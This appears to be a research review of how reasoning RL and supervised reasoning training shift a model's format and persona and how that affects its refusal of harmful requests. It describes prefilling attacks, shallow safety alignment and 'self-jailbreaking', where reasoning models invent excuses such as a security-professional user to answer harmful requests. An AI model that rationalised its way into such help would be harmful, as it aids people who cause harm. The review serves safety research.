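# Persona and output-format drift in reasoning RL, and its effect on refusal

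## How refusal is trained, and why reasoning training might move a model away from it

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek answer most requests but are meant to decline a few, such as a request for instructions on poisoning a reservoir. Developers have to train this behaviour, called refusal, because a language model that has only learned to predict web text has no settled habit of declining anything. Nearly all of that training uses chats between a user and a helpful, harmless assistant.

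Since late 2024, developers have also relied heavily on reasoning RL, which is reinforcement learning that rewards a model for correct answers to maths, code or logic problems, usually after long written working. Models get much better at such problems, but they may also start to treat harmful requests differently, even though the training contains none. One possible explanation is that reasoning RL makes a model write as if it were working through a problem, a style in which it was never taught to refuse. Judging that explanation requires knowing how models learn to refuse.

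### From text predictor to assistant

Every chat assistant starts as a base model, a neural network that developers train to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. A base model continues whatever document it is given. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the training that follows, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model from Meta. Given half a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model completed it with George W. Bush and then went on to write about executive orders, gambling law and the calendar.

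Supervised fine-tuning turns the pretrained model into one that answers requests. Developers collect requests with good replies and train the model to predict the replies. They leave the requests out of the loss so that the model learns to answer users rather than imitate them. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 used about 10,000 such examples, and Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million. Some datasets pair a harmful request with a refusal. *Safety Tax* (2025) compares two kinds written for reasoning models. In DirectRefusal, the thinking before the refusal is one fixed sentence saying that the model should not answer. In SafeChain, the thinking is long and varies with the question. For a request for classified FBI material, it starts with who might ask and why, and what the law forbids.

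Preference training comes next. People (or another model) compare two replies to the same request, and a reward model learns to score replies so that the scores reproduce the choices. In the usual version the probability that reply A beats reply B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant to maximise

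expected score − β × (divergence from the starting model),

where the second term, the KL penalty, stops the model from wandering too far in pursuit of a high score. If the raters favour replies that decline harmful requests, refusal earns a high score. Lambert lists safety among the early successes of the method.

All of this happens inside a chat template, the special tokens and role markers that wrap user and assistant turns before the model reads them. A language model reads one unbroken string, so the template has to mark who is speaking. In the book's example, a user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The string the model receives starts with a system turn containing the developer's instruction to talk like a pirate, followed by a user turn containing the question. Both turns have opening and closing markers. The string ends with a marker that opens the assistant's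 turn, and the model continues from there until it produces a closing marker.

Refusals in chat training come just after that last opening marker, so the training directly sets the probability of refusal only for harmful requests in this wrapping. The model may or may not refuse the same request in a different wrapping, depending on how the training generalises.

There is also evidence that safety training can be shallow. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) tested two chat models on HEx-PHI, a benchmark of harmful requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma-7b-1.1-IT opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%. Safety training had changed the models' predictions most over the first few tokens of the reply and much less afterwards. Both models are small and old, so these figures should not be taken to describe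 current assistants. The finding may still matter for reasoning models, because they open with reasoning rather than an apology.

### What reasoning RL rewards

The model writes several answers to each problem, a checker marks them, and an update to the weights makes the correct ones more likely. This cycle repeats over the same problems, sometimes for hundreds or thousands of passes. When the checker is a program rather than a person or a learned model, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). If the problem is to sum all primes below 20, the program extracts the number the model put in a box and compares it with 77. If the problem is to write a function that returns Fibonacci numbers, it runs the code on a few known cases. A correct answer typically earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0.

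Such a reward is task-only, meaning that it scores the benign task but not safety or manner. The clearest published case is R1-Zero, an experimental model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes its reward as the equally weighted sum of a term for accuracy and a term for putting the answer in the required format. A courteous answer and a curt one therefore earn the same reward if both are correct and properly formatted. Training favours curt answers if they are right more often, and the tone is free to drift if they are right equally often. The KL penalty might keep the tone from changing, but many reasoning recipes, including Magistral and Skywork OR-1, drop it. Even developers who keep the penalty compute it on the training problems, so it does not directly constrain how the model responds to a harmful request in an ordinary chat.

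Chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. When asked for a short poem about a goldfish, DeepSeek R1 first wrote several paragraphs of notes on bowls, fins and rhyme schemes, while DeepSeek V3, a related model without the long thinking stage, began with the poem. On hard problems, the notes can run to thousands of tokens. R1-Zero's answers grew longer during training, and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) points to phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively" as signs that the model is reconsidering what it has written. If this habit carries over to harmful requests, the model will write a good deal about the request before it reaches the point where it used to refuse.

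Some reasoning models are poor tests of how reasoning training affects refusal. R1-Zero went straight from base model to RL, so it had no trained refusal to lose. The released DeepSeek-R1 went through two rounds of supervised fine-tuning and two of RL. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes the last round as reintroducing preference rewards, so we can't tell from the final model's refusal rate what the earlier, task-only RL round contributed.

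Tülu 3 was trained in the relevant order, with supervised examples first, then preferences, then RLVR on about 10,000 prompts. According to Lambert, it kept its abilities across a broad set of tasks even though the RL stage used only maths prompts. This counts against the simple view that RL on one subject disrupts everything else, although the run was small and the result concerns general ability, not refusal. Some newer recipes train a set of specialists with RL and then have a single final model learn from all of them, so any change of manner would also have to carry over to that model.

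### One character among many

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, offers the best-developed explanation of why a change in a model's manner might affect refusal. It starts from the observation that predicting text well requires some grasp of who is writing it. A base model can therefore continue a text in the voice of many characters, or personas, such as a physicist, a troll or a villain in a novel. On this view, post-training selects one persona, the Assistant, and refines it. The Assistant's traits then largely determine how the trained model behaves.

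The chat template matters here because it marks which lines are the Assistant's. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats with no chat formatting. Instead of writing a poem, it treated the request as a field in a programming notebook and generated the rest of the file. So even a model with extensive assistant training can behave much like a base model when the chat formatting is missing.

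Marks and colleagues also predict that training the Assistant to give a particular reply to a prompt will make it more like the sort of character who would respond that way to that prompt. This could explain why models fine-tuned to write insecure code begin to express wishes to harm people, since someone who adds security holes unasked is likely to be malicious. The same training does not have this broad effect if the prompt explicitly asks for insecure code.

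The persona selection model does not by itself predict that reasoning RL lowers refusal. Solving a maths problem correctly, such as adding up the primes below 20, suggests that a character is competent without suggesting that it is willing to cause harm. The reward may still have a milder effect, favouring a character who never considers whether to decline, such as the implied author of a textbook solution.

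The separate claim that RL moves the character itself rests so far more on argument than on evidence. The forum post *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that the persona chosen during instruction tuning may not be stable under RL, because RL uses at least as much compute as pre-training and its data look quite different. The first reason is doubtful for the models that outsiders can study. DeepSeek used about 147,000 GPU-hours on RL for R1, roughly 5% of the 2.8 million it used to pre-train the underlying model, though the share has since grown elsewhere. The difference in data is the better reason. The post acknowledges that its framework rests on untested assumptions. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) concludes from measurements that post-training only loosely tethers models to the Assistant persona, but the drift it studied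 occurs within conversations, not over the course of RL.

Another forum post, *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models*, questions whether models can still be described as characters after heavy RL. It gives the example of a model that has learned to predict three people, rude Larry, polite Bob and clever Alice. Supervised training makes Alice more likely, and weak RL may do the same, but strong RL optimises for whatever earns reward. The post cites chains of thought that become harder for people to read as a sign that no human-like character is producing them. In that case refusal might still fall, but researchers looking for a new persona would not find one. Marks and colleagues also leave the question open. They did not find that their model became a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew a great deal, but they think it could.

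### The context-shift hypothesis

Together, these points lead to the context-shift hypothesis, which is that reasoning RL lowers refusal by moving the model out of the format and persona in which it learned to refuse. The hypothesis depends on four linked claims.

1. Reasoning RL changes the format and voice of the model's answers.
2. The change shows in the model's internal representation of its persona, and not only in its wording.
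3. Refusal depends on the chat context, so the model declines less reliably outside it.
4. Refusal therefore falls after reasoning RL, even though the reward never touched it.

Evidence for one link in the argument is not evidence for the next. A model could write in think tags and numbered steps while its internal persona stays the same. Lu and colleagues found that coding and other bounded tasks keep models close to the Assistant persona, which counts against the expectation that maths and code pull them away from it.

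Experiments that change only the persona in the prompt, not the weights, give some direct evidence that refusal depends on context. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), a "Safety Monitor" persona raised refusal on JailbreakBench, a set of attacks on safety training, from 53.2% to 70.9%. Part of that gain is surely obedience, since a safety monitor's job is to refuse. This objection applies less to *Persistent Personas?* (2025), where models with an assigned persona complied with harmful requests more often than the same models without one, at least early in the conversation. They also refused harmless requests more often, so the persona seems to have made them worse at distinguishing the two kinds of request, not just less cautious.

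Marks and colleagues report an observation that counts against this hypothesis. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a plain document, with no user or assistant, that purported to explain how to make anthrax. The model changed the subject every time. They report that post-trained models generally resist certain extremely harmful content even outside the Assistant's turns, and suggest as one explanation that the Assistant's traits carry over into everything the model writes. If refusal of the most harmful requests extends that far, a change of format should not remove it. The hypothesis would then be most likely to hold for moderately harmful requests, or for models that had lighter safety training.

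Researchers dispute whether reasoning training makes models less likely to refuse harmful requests. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) claims, based on experiments and theory, that RLVR can improve reasoning without degrading safety. If that holds generally, there is no drop in refusal to explain.

### Template, format and persona

People often conflate the input template, the output format and the persona. The input template is the text the developer wraps around the request. The output format is the visible form of the answer, such as think tags, numbered steps, code or a boxed result. A format reward can enforce part of this format, and the rest emerges in training. The persona is the character that the text expresses. Nobody sets it directly during reasoning RL, and researchers have to infer it from the wording or the model's activations.

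The chat template, output format and persona can each change independently. Zephyr and Tülu models mark the same user and assistant roles with different tokens, which is only a difference in template. Qwen 3 and several other open models can turn long thinking on or off through the system prompt, so the same weights produce two output formats. The pirate in the helicopter example still answers in an ordinary assistant turn, so only the persona has changed.

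In practice, the three changes tend to occur together. R1-Zero was trained with a system prompt that required a fixed reasoning format, and comparing it with an ordinary chat model would mix all three changes with the effect of its missing safety training. If swapping the template restores refusal, that shows the template matters, but whether the persona also returned has to be measured separately. Persona has also received the least attention. According to *PerMix-RLVR* (2026), research on RLVR has focused on average task performance and sample efficiency and has seldom examined what happens when the persona in the system prompt changes.

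### Displaced or weakened refusal

In a hypothetical example, a model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests before reasoning RL and 60 of 100 afterwards, when it answers in its new reasoning format. If the trained model still refuses 95 when it is returned to its old chat context, its refusal has been displaced, meaning that the drop occurs only in the new context. If it refuses 60 there as well, its refusal has been weakened. A result of 80 would mean some of each. A developer can perhaps deal with displaced refusal by changing a prompt or adding a few examples in the new format, but weakened refusal requires repeating the safety training.

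A proper test also needs the model's refusal rate in the new format before RL. If that rate was already 60%, RL did not weaken refusal, and the developer has only switched the model to a format where its refusals never worked well.

There are three main alternative explanations to context shift. Reasoning and refusal may rely on overlapping weights, so that improving one damages the other. RL may narrow the range of answers a model gives, so that refusals drop out. Or a thinking block may delay the decision to refuse until the model is already working on the request. The context-shift hypothesis makes four predictions that distinguish it from these explanations.

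1. The fall in refusal occurs only in the new format. If overlapping weights were to blame, one would expect a fall in the old chat context too. The thinking-block explanation also expects the damage to stay in the new format, so the test has to include answers in the new voice without a thinking block.

2. Restoring the old template or persona restores refusal, with no further training. The catch is that a cautious persona makes almost any model refuse more, as the "Safety Monitor" result shows. The same prompt or intervention should therefore go to the model from before RL as well, and only the extra gain in the trained model counts.

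3. Larger shifts in persona go with larger falls in refusal, across models or across checkpoints of a single run. This is the easiest prediction to confirm by accident. Longer training could increase both even if neither causes the other, so the useful comparisons are between models with similar amounts of training and different shifts.

4. Reasoning RL in a template unlike the deployed one protects refusal in the deployed one. If refusal belongs to a context, changes that the model learns elsewhere should leave it alone. But developers want the new skill at maths to carry over to the deployed template, and the prediction needs the skill to cross while the manner stays behind. Nothing in the hypothesis guarantees that training will separate them so neatly.

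## What reasoning RL does to a model's format and voice

The context-shift hypothesis starts from the claim that reasoning RL changes how a model writes. It clearly does so on maths problems, sometimes within one pass over the training questions. The effect on refusal depends on whether this change carries over to ordinary chat prompts. There is little evidence on this, and most of it suggests that RL changes a model less than supervised training on reasoning from another source does.

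### Convergence on one format

Most RL studies start from models whose pretraining data nobody outside the developer has seen, so when a style appears during RL it is hard to say where it came from. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, got round this by pretraining their own small models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on known mixtures of public data. Most mixtures combined general mathematical text with one or more of three sets of worked problems, each in a recognisable format:

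- TinyGSM answers every question with a short Python function that always has the same name.
- OpenMathInstruct1 also uses code, but puts it between special tags.
- OpenMathInstruct2 uses ordinary prose and ends with a boxed answer.

The researchers could therefore tell which source a model was imitating by searching its answers for these marks. They counted any answer without the code formats as prose.

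They then ran RL on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with a task-only reward. In the main experiment, a 150-million-parameter model trained on all three sources began with a mixture of formats. Within the first epoch (one pass over the questions), it switched to TinyGSM-style code, and its largest gain in accuracy came at the same time.

Accuracy on a single attempt, called pass@1, improved most visibly. Accuracy based on the most common of 64 answers rose by about 5%, but pass@64, the share of questions with at least one correct answer in 64 attempts, fell slightly towards the end. So the model became more reliable on problems it could already solve some of the time, but its answers became somewhat less varied. This loss of variety also fits the rival explanation that refusals disappear because RL narrows the range of a model's answers, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between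 the two explanations.

Removing the KL penalty made little difference, which suggests that the default coefficient of 0.001 was too weak to preserve the model's output format. With PPO, the RL algorithm in the main runs, raising the coefficient to 0.01 let the model keep some of its prose answers, with a similar pass@1 and no drop in pass@64. With GRPO, which scores each answer against other answers to the same question, the model converged on TinyGSM code even at 0.01.

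*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains why developers of reasoning models feel free to drop the KL penalty. In preference training, the penalty keeps the model close to text that the reward model can score reliably. A program that checks answers doesn't have this limitation, so the penalty seems to use memory and computation for no benefit. The argument is sound with respect to the reward, but it doesn't address any effect the penalty has on tone.

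The format RL will settle on is hard to predict. With one pretraining mixture, 62% of the model's answers before RL were in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in TinyGSM's, yet RL settled on TinyGSM. With twice as much OpenMathInstruct1 in the mixture, the shares before RL were similar and the TinyGSM answers were more accurate, but RL settled on OpenMathInstruct1 and accuracy dropped. The 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on all three sources moved to prose, although prose was its rarest format before RL and its TinyGSM code was more accurate. RL can evidently push a model towards ordinary prose as well as away from it.

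Smaller habits shifted too. One model had seen only TinyGSM, so it had no other format to drop. During RL it increasingly copied the question into the comment at the top of its function, and it settled on one style of quotation mark for that comment. The checker runs the code and checks only the number it outputs, so the quotation style changed even though it can't have affected the reward.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on chess and found that the effect of RL varied with the difficulty of the puzzle. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it also brought out correct moves that had been nearly absent and reinforced some wrong ones. This complicates the idea, suggested by the title *Echo Chamber*, that RL only amplifies what pretraining put there.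 These models reason in chess moves and have no prose style, but the result is a reason not to assume that the voice a model has after long RL is one it often used before.

Zhao and colleagues tested only maths questions, on models with no chat training. Their experiments are good evidence that a task-only reward can change a model's format quickly, so that part of the first link seems secure. But the models had no assistant persona to lose, and we don't know how they would have answered a request for a poem.

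### The R1-Zero template

To train R1-Zero, DeepSeek placed every question inside a short template describing a conversation in which "The user asks a question, and the Assistant solves it." The assistant thinks inside one pair of tags, then answers inside another. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the team deliberately limited the template to structure so that they could watch the model develop without steering the content.

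The template's wording slightly favors answering, though. It describes an assistant that solves every question it receives, with no exception for questions it should decline. A model can pick up this role from the prompt before RL changes any weights. But the template still uses the name "Assistant", which may also evoke some of the usual persona.

Liu and colleagues tested how much such wording matters by giving base models maths questions inside the R1-Zero template, inside a Qwen chat-style template that asks for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed answer, and with no template. Llama and DeepSeek base models answered questions more often inside the R1-Zero template, where they might otherwise have just continued the text. Qwen2.5 models did best with no template, answering every question.

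The prompt format had a large effect on accuracy. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% across five benchmarks with no template, 26.5% with the Qwen template, and 23.8% with the traditional method of showing four worked examples first. It scored 0.0% with the R1-Zero template. The frequently cited improvement of about 60% is the relative gain from worked examples to no template, and does not involve the R1-Zero template. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen pretrained these models on questions joined directly to their answers, which would make questions without a template the familiar format.

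They then ran RL on the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with each template. The runs started from very different accuracies, but with suitable training questions they all ended at around 40%. Part of the apparent learning was therefore the model recovering from damage the template had done. This recovery required more varied questions, and with the R1-Zero template, a narrow question set left the model on a lower plateau. With the Qwen template, the best result came from training on GSM8K, whose questions are much easier than the test problems.

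This result parallels displaced refusal. Changing the template nearly eliminated an ability that the weights still contained, and RL restored accuracy because the reward measured it. If a new template suppressed refusal in the same way, a task-only reward would not train the model to recover it. The parallel is limited because these were base models with no safety training, and a score of zero may partly mean that the grader could not find an answer in the expected form. The result also suggests that the size of any shift depends on the training recipe, since a chat model trained with RL in its usual chat template has much less of a mismatch to correct.

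RL may not be the source of R1-Zero's reflective voice either. DeepSeek describes an "aha moment" in training, when the model began to use the word "wait" much more often and to rethink its work in a humanlike tone. Liu and colleagues gave 500 maths questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero was trained, and found that its responses already contained "Aha" and "wait". In one response, the model described an awkward silence and then said it was overthinking. The test used the R1-Zero prompt template, which may have encouraged this style. R1-Zero reflected more often than the base model, so RL seems to have amplified this voice rather than created it.

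The clearest sign of drift in R1-Zero is language mixing. DeepSeek reports that the model sometimes combined English and Chinese in a single chain of thought and that its reasoning was hard to read. It attributes the mixing to the base model's training data, which were mostly in those two languages. When training the later R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. This made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance. Switching languages may have helped the model a little, or adding any second goal may reduce performance on the main one.

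DeepSeek also started R1's training with a few thousand examples of conversational reasoning. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares replies to general requests, R1-Zero scored 24.7, while the model trained on those examples scored 50.1 before any reasoning RL. So a modest amount of supervised data produced a much better conversationalist than reasoning RL on a base model did.

### Whether a maths format spreads to other prompts

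A model that writes only code on maths problems may still write normally elsewhere. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) gives the best reason to think so. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, on an invented arithmetic in which symbols stand for numbers. In an evaluation problem, the model has to find the result from a starting value and a list of operations. In an inversion problem, it has to find the starting value from the result.

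Evaluation and inversion problems can both be solved by working forwards through the operations or backwards from the end, but forwards is easier for evaluation and backwards is easier for inversion. The researchers first taught the model both methods with supervised examples that paired problems and methods at random, then ran RL on longer problems. Accuracy rose to at least 95% on both kinds of problem, and the model learned to use the easier method for each. Most of this change in method took about 40 training steps. Models that had learned only the forwards method stalled at about 60% accuracy, and those that had learned only the backwards method stalled at about 50%.

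When the researchers made 90% of the problems evaluation problems, the share of forward answers rose to match. The model was still choosing a method to suit each problem, and the share rose because the mix of problems had changed. Someone counting only formats could have mistaken this for RL pushing the model towards forward reasoning in general. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest that the rise of backtracking in models like R1-Zero may have a similar explanation.

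The outcome in *Echo Chamber* may differ because grade-school word problems are similar enough for one format to work for all of them. The KL penalty may also matter. *Select and Improve* used 0.05, fifty times the default in *Echo Chamber*, and tested only one other value, 0.1.

The experiment shows that RL can teach a model to use different styles for different problems. If models generally learn to do this, a format learned on maths could stay confined to maths. I would be cautious about that inference, because the model was trained on both kinds of problem and lost reward for using the wrong method. Ordinary reasoning RL includes no creative writing or harmful requests, so it doesn't teach the model where to stop using the new style. Both styles in the experiment were also ways of doing arithmetic, and the researchers tested no chat prompts.

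Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, did test other prompts. They trained versions of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same set of maths problems. The supervised versions imitated a larger model's correct solutions, while the RL version was rewarded for correct answers. The researchers compared each version's predictions with the base model's, both on maths and on other tasks such as conversational question answering. RL changed the predictions far less than supervised training did on both kinds of task. On maths, the words RL shifted most were logical connectives such as "But" and "So".

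Two other comparisons had similar results. *SRFT* (2025) found that RL on Qwen-2.5-Math-7B changed the probabilities of a small subset of tokens and left numbers and proof statements largely unchanged, whereas supervised fine-tuning altered the whole response. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that maths-only RL preserves a more even mix of skills on non-reasoning tasks, though this result concerns skills rather than style.

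A small change in predictions could still change the voice noticeably, because connectives carry much of a text's manner but little of its content. In chat models, safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of a reply, so a shift in those tokens alone could turn a refusal into an answer. The internal measurements by Huan and colleagues are less reassuring than the predictions. They reduced the model's activations to two dimensions and measured how far the average position moved. On maths, it moved 8.5 for RL and 19.2 for supervised training on long reasoning. On non-reasoning tasks, the shifts were nearly the same, at 36.9 and 38.2. We can't tell from this measure whether any of that movement concerns persona.

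IFEval, a test of instruction following, asks for replies in a particular form, such as one that ends with a set phrase, so a model stuck in its maths format should do badly. Huan and colleagues' RL model scored 70.0, against 69.2 for the base model, while their two supervised versions fell to about 42. In DeepSeek's R1 development, the first stage of reasoning RL moved the score from 71.7 to 72.0. RL evidently left both models able to write in the form a user requested, but their default style could still have changed.

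That DeepSeek stage is also the nearest thing to a before-and-after comparison on chat prompts. Accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 59.0% to 74.0%. On two chat benchmarks scored by a judge model, AlpacaEval rose from 50.1 to 55.8 and ArenaHard fell from 77.0 to 73.2. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that reasoning RL had limited influence on the preferences these benchmarks measure. However, the reward included the language-consistency term, so it was not based on the task alone, and a judge might give a warm reply and a dry one the same score.

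None of these studies directly tests whether maths-only RL spreads a mathematical voice into ordinary chat, so this is still a conjecture. A direct test would count the apologies, hedges and boxed answers in a finished chat model's replies to the same everyday questions before and after maths-only RL.

### Long thoughts and ordinary answers

*Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) compares reasoning models with chat models on general tasks, instruction following and safety, and counts the tokens in the thoughts and final answers separately. These counts help test whether reasoning models are terse, as one might expect given that a checker doesn't reward pleasantries. Most of the reasoning models came from distillation, which here means supervised training of a chat model on reasoning written by a stronger model.

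| Reasoning model | Training | Thought tokens | Answer tokens | Answer tokens of the original chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker-7B | Distillation | 2,655 | 402 | 399 |
| OpenThinker-32B | Distillation | 2,444 | 385 | 350 |
| s1.1-32B | Distillation | 2,711 | 636 | 350 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Distillation | 868 | 320 | 385 |
| QwQ-32B | Large-scale RL | 1,412 | 495 | No original listed |

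Only R1-Distill-Llama-70B gives shorter final answers than the chat model it came from, by about 17%. OpenThinker-7B's answers are almost the same length as its chat model's, and s1.1-32B's are more than 80% longer. With their thoughts included, all of these models write far more than a chat model does, so "terse" is the wrong word for their length.

Length is a crude measure of voice, since a 400-token answer can be friendly or brusque. If the average lengths include the safety benchmarks, they also depend on the refusal rate. Refusals are usually short, so a model that refuses less often will write longer answers on average even if nothing else changes.

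The figures also don't isolate the effect of RL. QwQ-32B is the only RL-trained model in the table, and the paper doesn't list a chat model that it was trained from. Its answers are longer than the 350 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a chat model of the same size, but the two may differ in many ways besides RL. Zhao, Sui and colleagues acknowledge that a proper comparison would need intermediate checkpoints, which developers have not released.

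Even a clean comparison of lengths would need care, because some RL algorithms affect length by accident. Liu and colleagues traced one such effect to GRPO, which divides the reward or penalty for an answer by its number of tokens. If two wrong answers each earn a penalty of −1, each token of a 100-token answer receives −0.01 and each token of a 1,000-token answer only −0.001, so training discourages the long wrong answer less. Among correct answers, the division favours short ones. They found a similar fault in all five open-source PPO implementations that they list. When they removed the division from GRPO, along with a second adjustment for question difficulty, wrong answers became much shorter and accuracy held up. Some of the growth in reasoning length that people have interpreted as a change in how models think may be a side effect of this division.

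## Refusal rates before and after reasoning training

Several studies find that chat models refuse far fewer harmful requests after supervised training on written reasoning. The evidence on reasoning RL is much thinner. The most striking study includes two models that it describes as trained by RL alone, but neither was an ordinary chat model when its RL began. Another study applied RL to ordinary chat models and found only small changes in refusal, but the training barely improved their maths. The fall in refusal that the context-shift hypothesis is meant to explain is therefore well established only for supervised training.

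### From under 5% to over 60%

In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) compared nine reasoning models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters with the non-reasoning models they list as the parents. They gave each model the 313 requests in StrongREJECT, a benchmark of plainly harmful requests on subjects such as violence, disinformation and illegal goods, without using any tricks to bypass safety training. Each reasoning model generated 500 tokens of reasoning and then answered. GPT-5 rated only the answer, not the reasoning, on a scale from 1 (no help) to 5 (expert instructions).

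The parent models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the requests, and the reasoning models to between 60% and 95%. One reasoning model, s1.1-7B, is a Qwen chat model that its developers fine-tuned on only 1,000 worked problems. Without an attack, it gave harmful answers to 80.2% of the requests. A prefilling attack, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, raised the rate only to 92.1%.

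These rates count any answer that scored above 1, including answers that scored 2 for giving one useful detail or some vague guidance. This threshold probably doesn't explain most of the rise, because Yong and Bach examined 102 cases in which s1.1-7B reasoned its way into helping, and about 90% of those answers scored 3, which means an accurate outline with some specific details. The effect of the 500-token limit on thinking is harder to assess. Most of the reasoning models that Zhao, Sui and colleagues measured used well over 1,000 thinking tokens on average, so the limit may have cut off some models' reasoning before it reached the point of helping or refusing.

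Yong and Bach also asked three of the reasoning models whether each request was safe or unsafe, and the models labelled 95–99% of them unsafe. They conclude that the models still understand harm and help anyway. This is limited evidence, because every request was harmful and a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%. But the prompt asked for the verdict in a box, as a maths problem would. If the models really were telling harmful requests from harmless ones, they can do so in the problem-solving format, even though they mostly don't refuse in it.

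In its thinking, a model often notes that a request is illegal and then finds a reason to help, such as that the user might be a security professional or writing a story. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. It accounts for 20–60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model, so in many cases the model helped without any such excuse. They searched the training data of s1.1 for common excuses, including "hypothetical" and "maybe the user", and found none. They also report that the model recognised the harm in more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases. That figure is high partly by definition, since their instructions to the GPT-5 grader define self-jailbreaking as rationalising a request that the model understands to be harmful.

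The excuses can also make models with no reasoning training comply. When Yong and Bach added sentences from s1.1-7B's thinking to the harmful requests, the original Qwen model gave more harmful answers, as did chat models from the Gemma and Llama families. These models' chat training was intact, so the result favours the thinking-block explanation over damage to the weights, at least for these cases.

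The tone of the reasoning fits the context-shift hypothesis better in some models than in others. When asked how to make a pipe bomb deadlier, s1.1-7B starts "Okay, so I need to figure out how", as if someone had set it an exercise. When asked what content would incite hatred of a religion, it begins to speak as the person with the problem and invents a friend who keeps asking it for ideas. An ordinary assistant seems unlikely to do that. But s1.1 learned to reason by imitating written examples rather than through RL. Yong and Bach list UniReason as RL-only, and the one example they print from it reads quite differently. It discusses the law on silencing a pistol in impersonal prose, offers some ideas "for educational and theoretical purposes", and reminds the user to obey local regulations. The response sounds much more like an assistant with poor judgement than like someone solving a problem.

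### Where the RL-only models started

Yong and Bach use UniReason and Nemotron, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from Nvidia, to argue that the problem also arises with "only reinforcement learning". Neither model supports that claim, because neither started RL as a chat model that refused harmful requests.

According to a footnote to Yong and Bach's table of models, Nemotron began as a Qwen2.5 chat model, became a reasoning model through distillation from DeepSeek-R1, and then went through RL. Yong and Bach compare the final model with the original chat model, so the rise they report combines the effects of distillation and RL. Distillation could account for all of it, since two other R1-distilled models in the study, which had no RL of their own, also gave harmful answers to at least 60% of requests. Comparing Nemotron with the distilled model it started from would isolate the effect of RL,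 but Yong and Bach do not make that comparison.

Huan and colleagues trained UniReason with RL on about 47,000 maths problems, starting from Qwen3-14B-Base, which had no chat training. Yong and Bach give the parent only as "Qwen3" with 14 billion parameters. They probably tested the chat version, because the parent's harmful-answer rate was under 5%, which would be very low for a pretrained model. Qwen2.5-7B, an older pretrained model, gave harmful answers to 26% of requests in another study, under a stricter definition of harm. If Yong and Bach did test the chat version, the UniReason figures compare two separate descendants of the same base model, one with chat training and one with maths RL, and show only the expected result that maths RL doesn't teach a model to refuse.

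Yong and Bach tested only the RL version of UniReason. Harmful-answer rates for its supervised counterparts and for Qwen3-14B-Base would show how much each kind of training changes a model's response to harmful requests, but not what happens to trained refusal.

Six of the other seven models learned to reason through supervised training, followed in one case by RL, and Yong and Bach list the seventh model's training as unknown. The jump from under 5% to over 60% is therefore good evidence about supervised reasoning training, but the data include no clean case of a chat model losing its refusals through RL.

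### RL on models that already refuse

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, by researchers at Duke University and Amazon, includes three such cases: two Qwen2.5 chat models with 7 billion parameters and one with 32 billion, each trained with RLVR on maths or code. The study also covers three RLVR models trained from pretrained checkpoints and two models that learned to reason through supervised fine-tuning.

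The researchers gave every model 1,418 harmful prompts from five benchmarks. A thousand came from BeaverTails, a broad collection of harmful requests, and the rest covered hate speech, controversial topics, physical safety and general harm. One automatic judge, from the HarmBench project, classified each answer as harmful or not, and another scored its harmfulness from 0 to 4.

On average, RLVR lowered the harmful-answer rate by 3.2 percentage points and left the harmfulness score almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning raised the rate by about 25 points and the score by 0.83.

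The table gives each model's average refusal rate across all five benchmarks, weighted by the number of prompts in each. Rates vary considerably between benchmarks, which these averages don't show.

| Starting model | Reasoning training | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (pretrained) | RLVR on maths, GRPO | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (pretrained) | RLVR on maths, GRPO | 59.8% | 51.0% |
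| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (pretrained) | RLVR on maths, REINFORCE++ | 59.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (chat) | RLVR on code, GRPO | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (chat) | RLVR on maths, GRPO | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (chat) | RLVR on maths, GRPO | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (chat) | Supervised (OpenThinker) | 9.8% | 25.0% |
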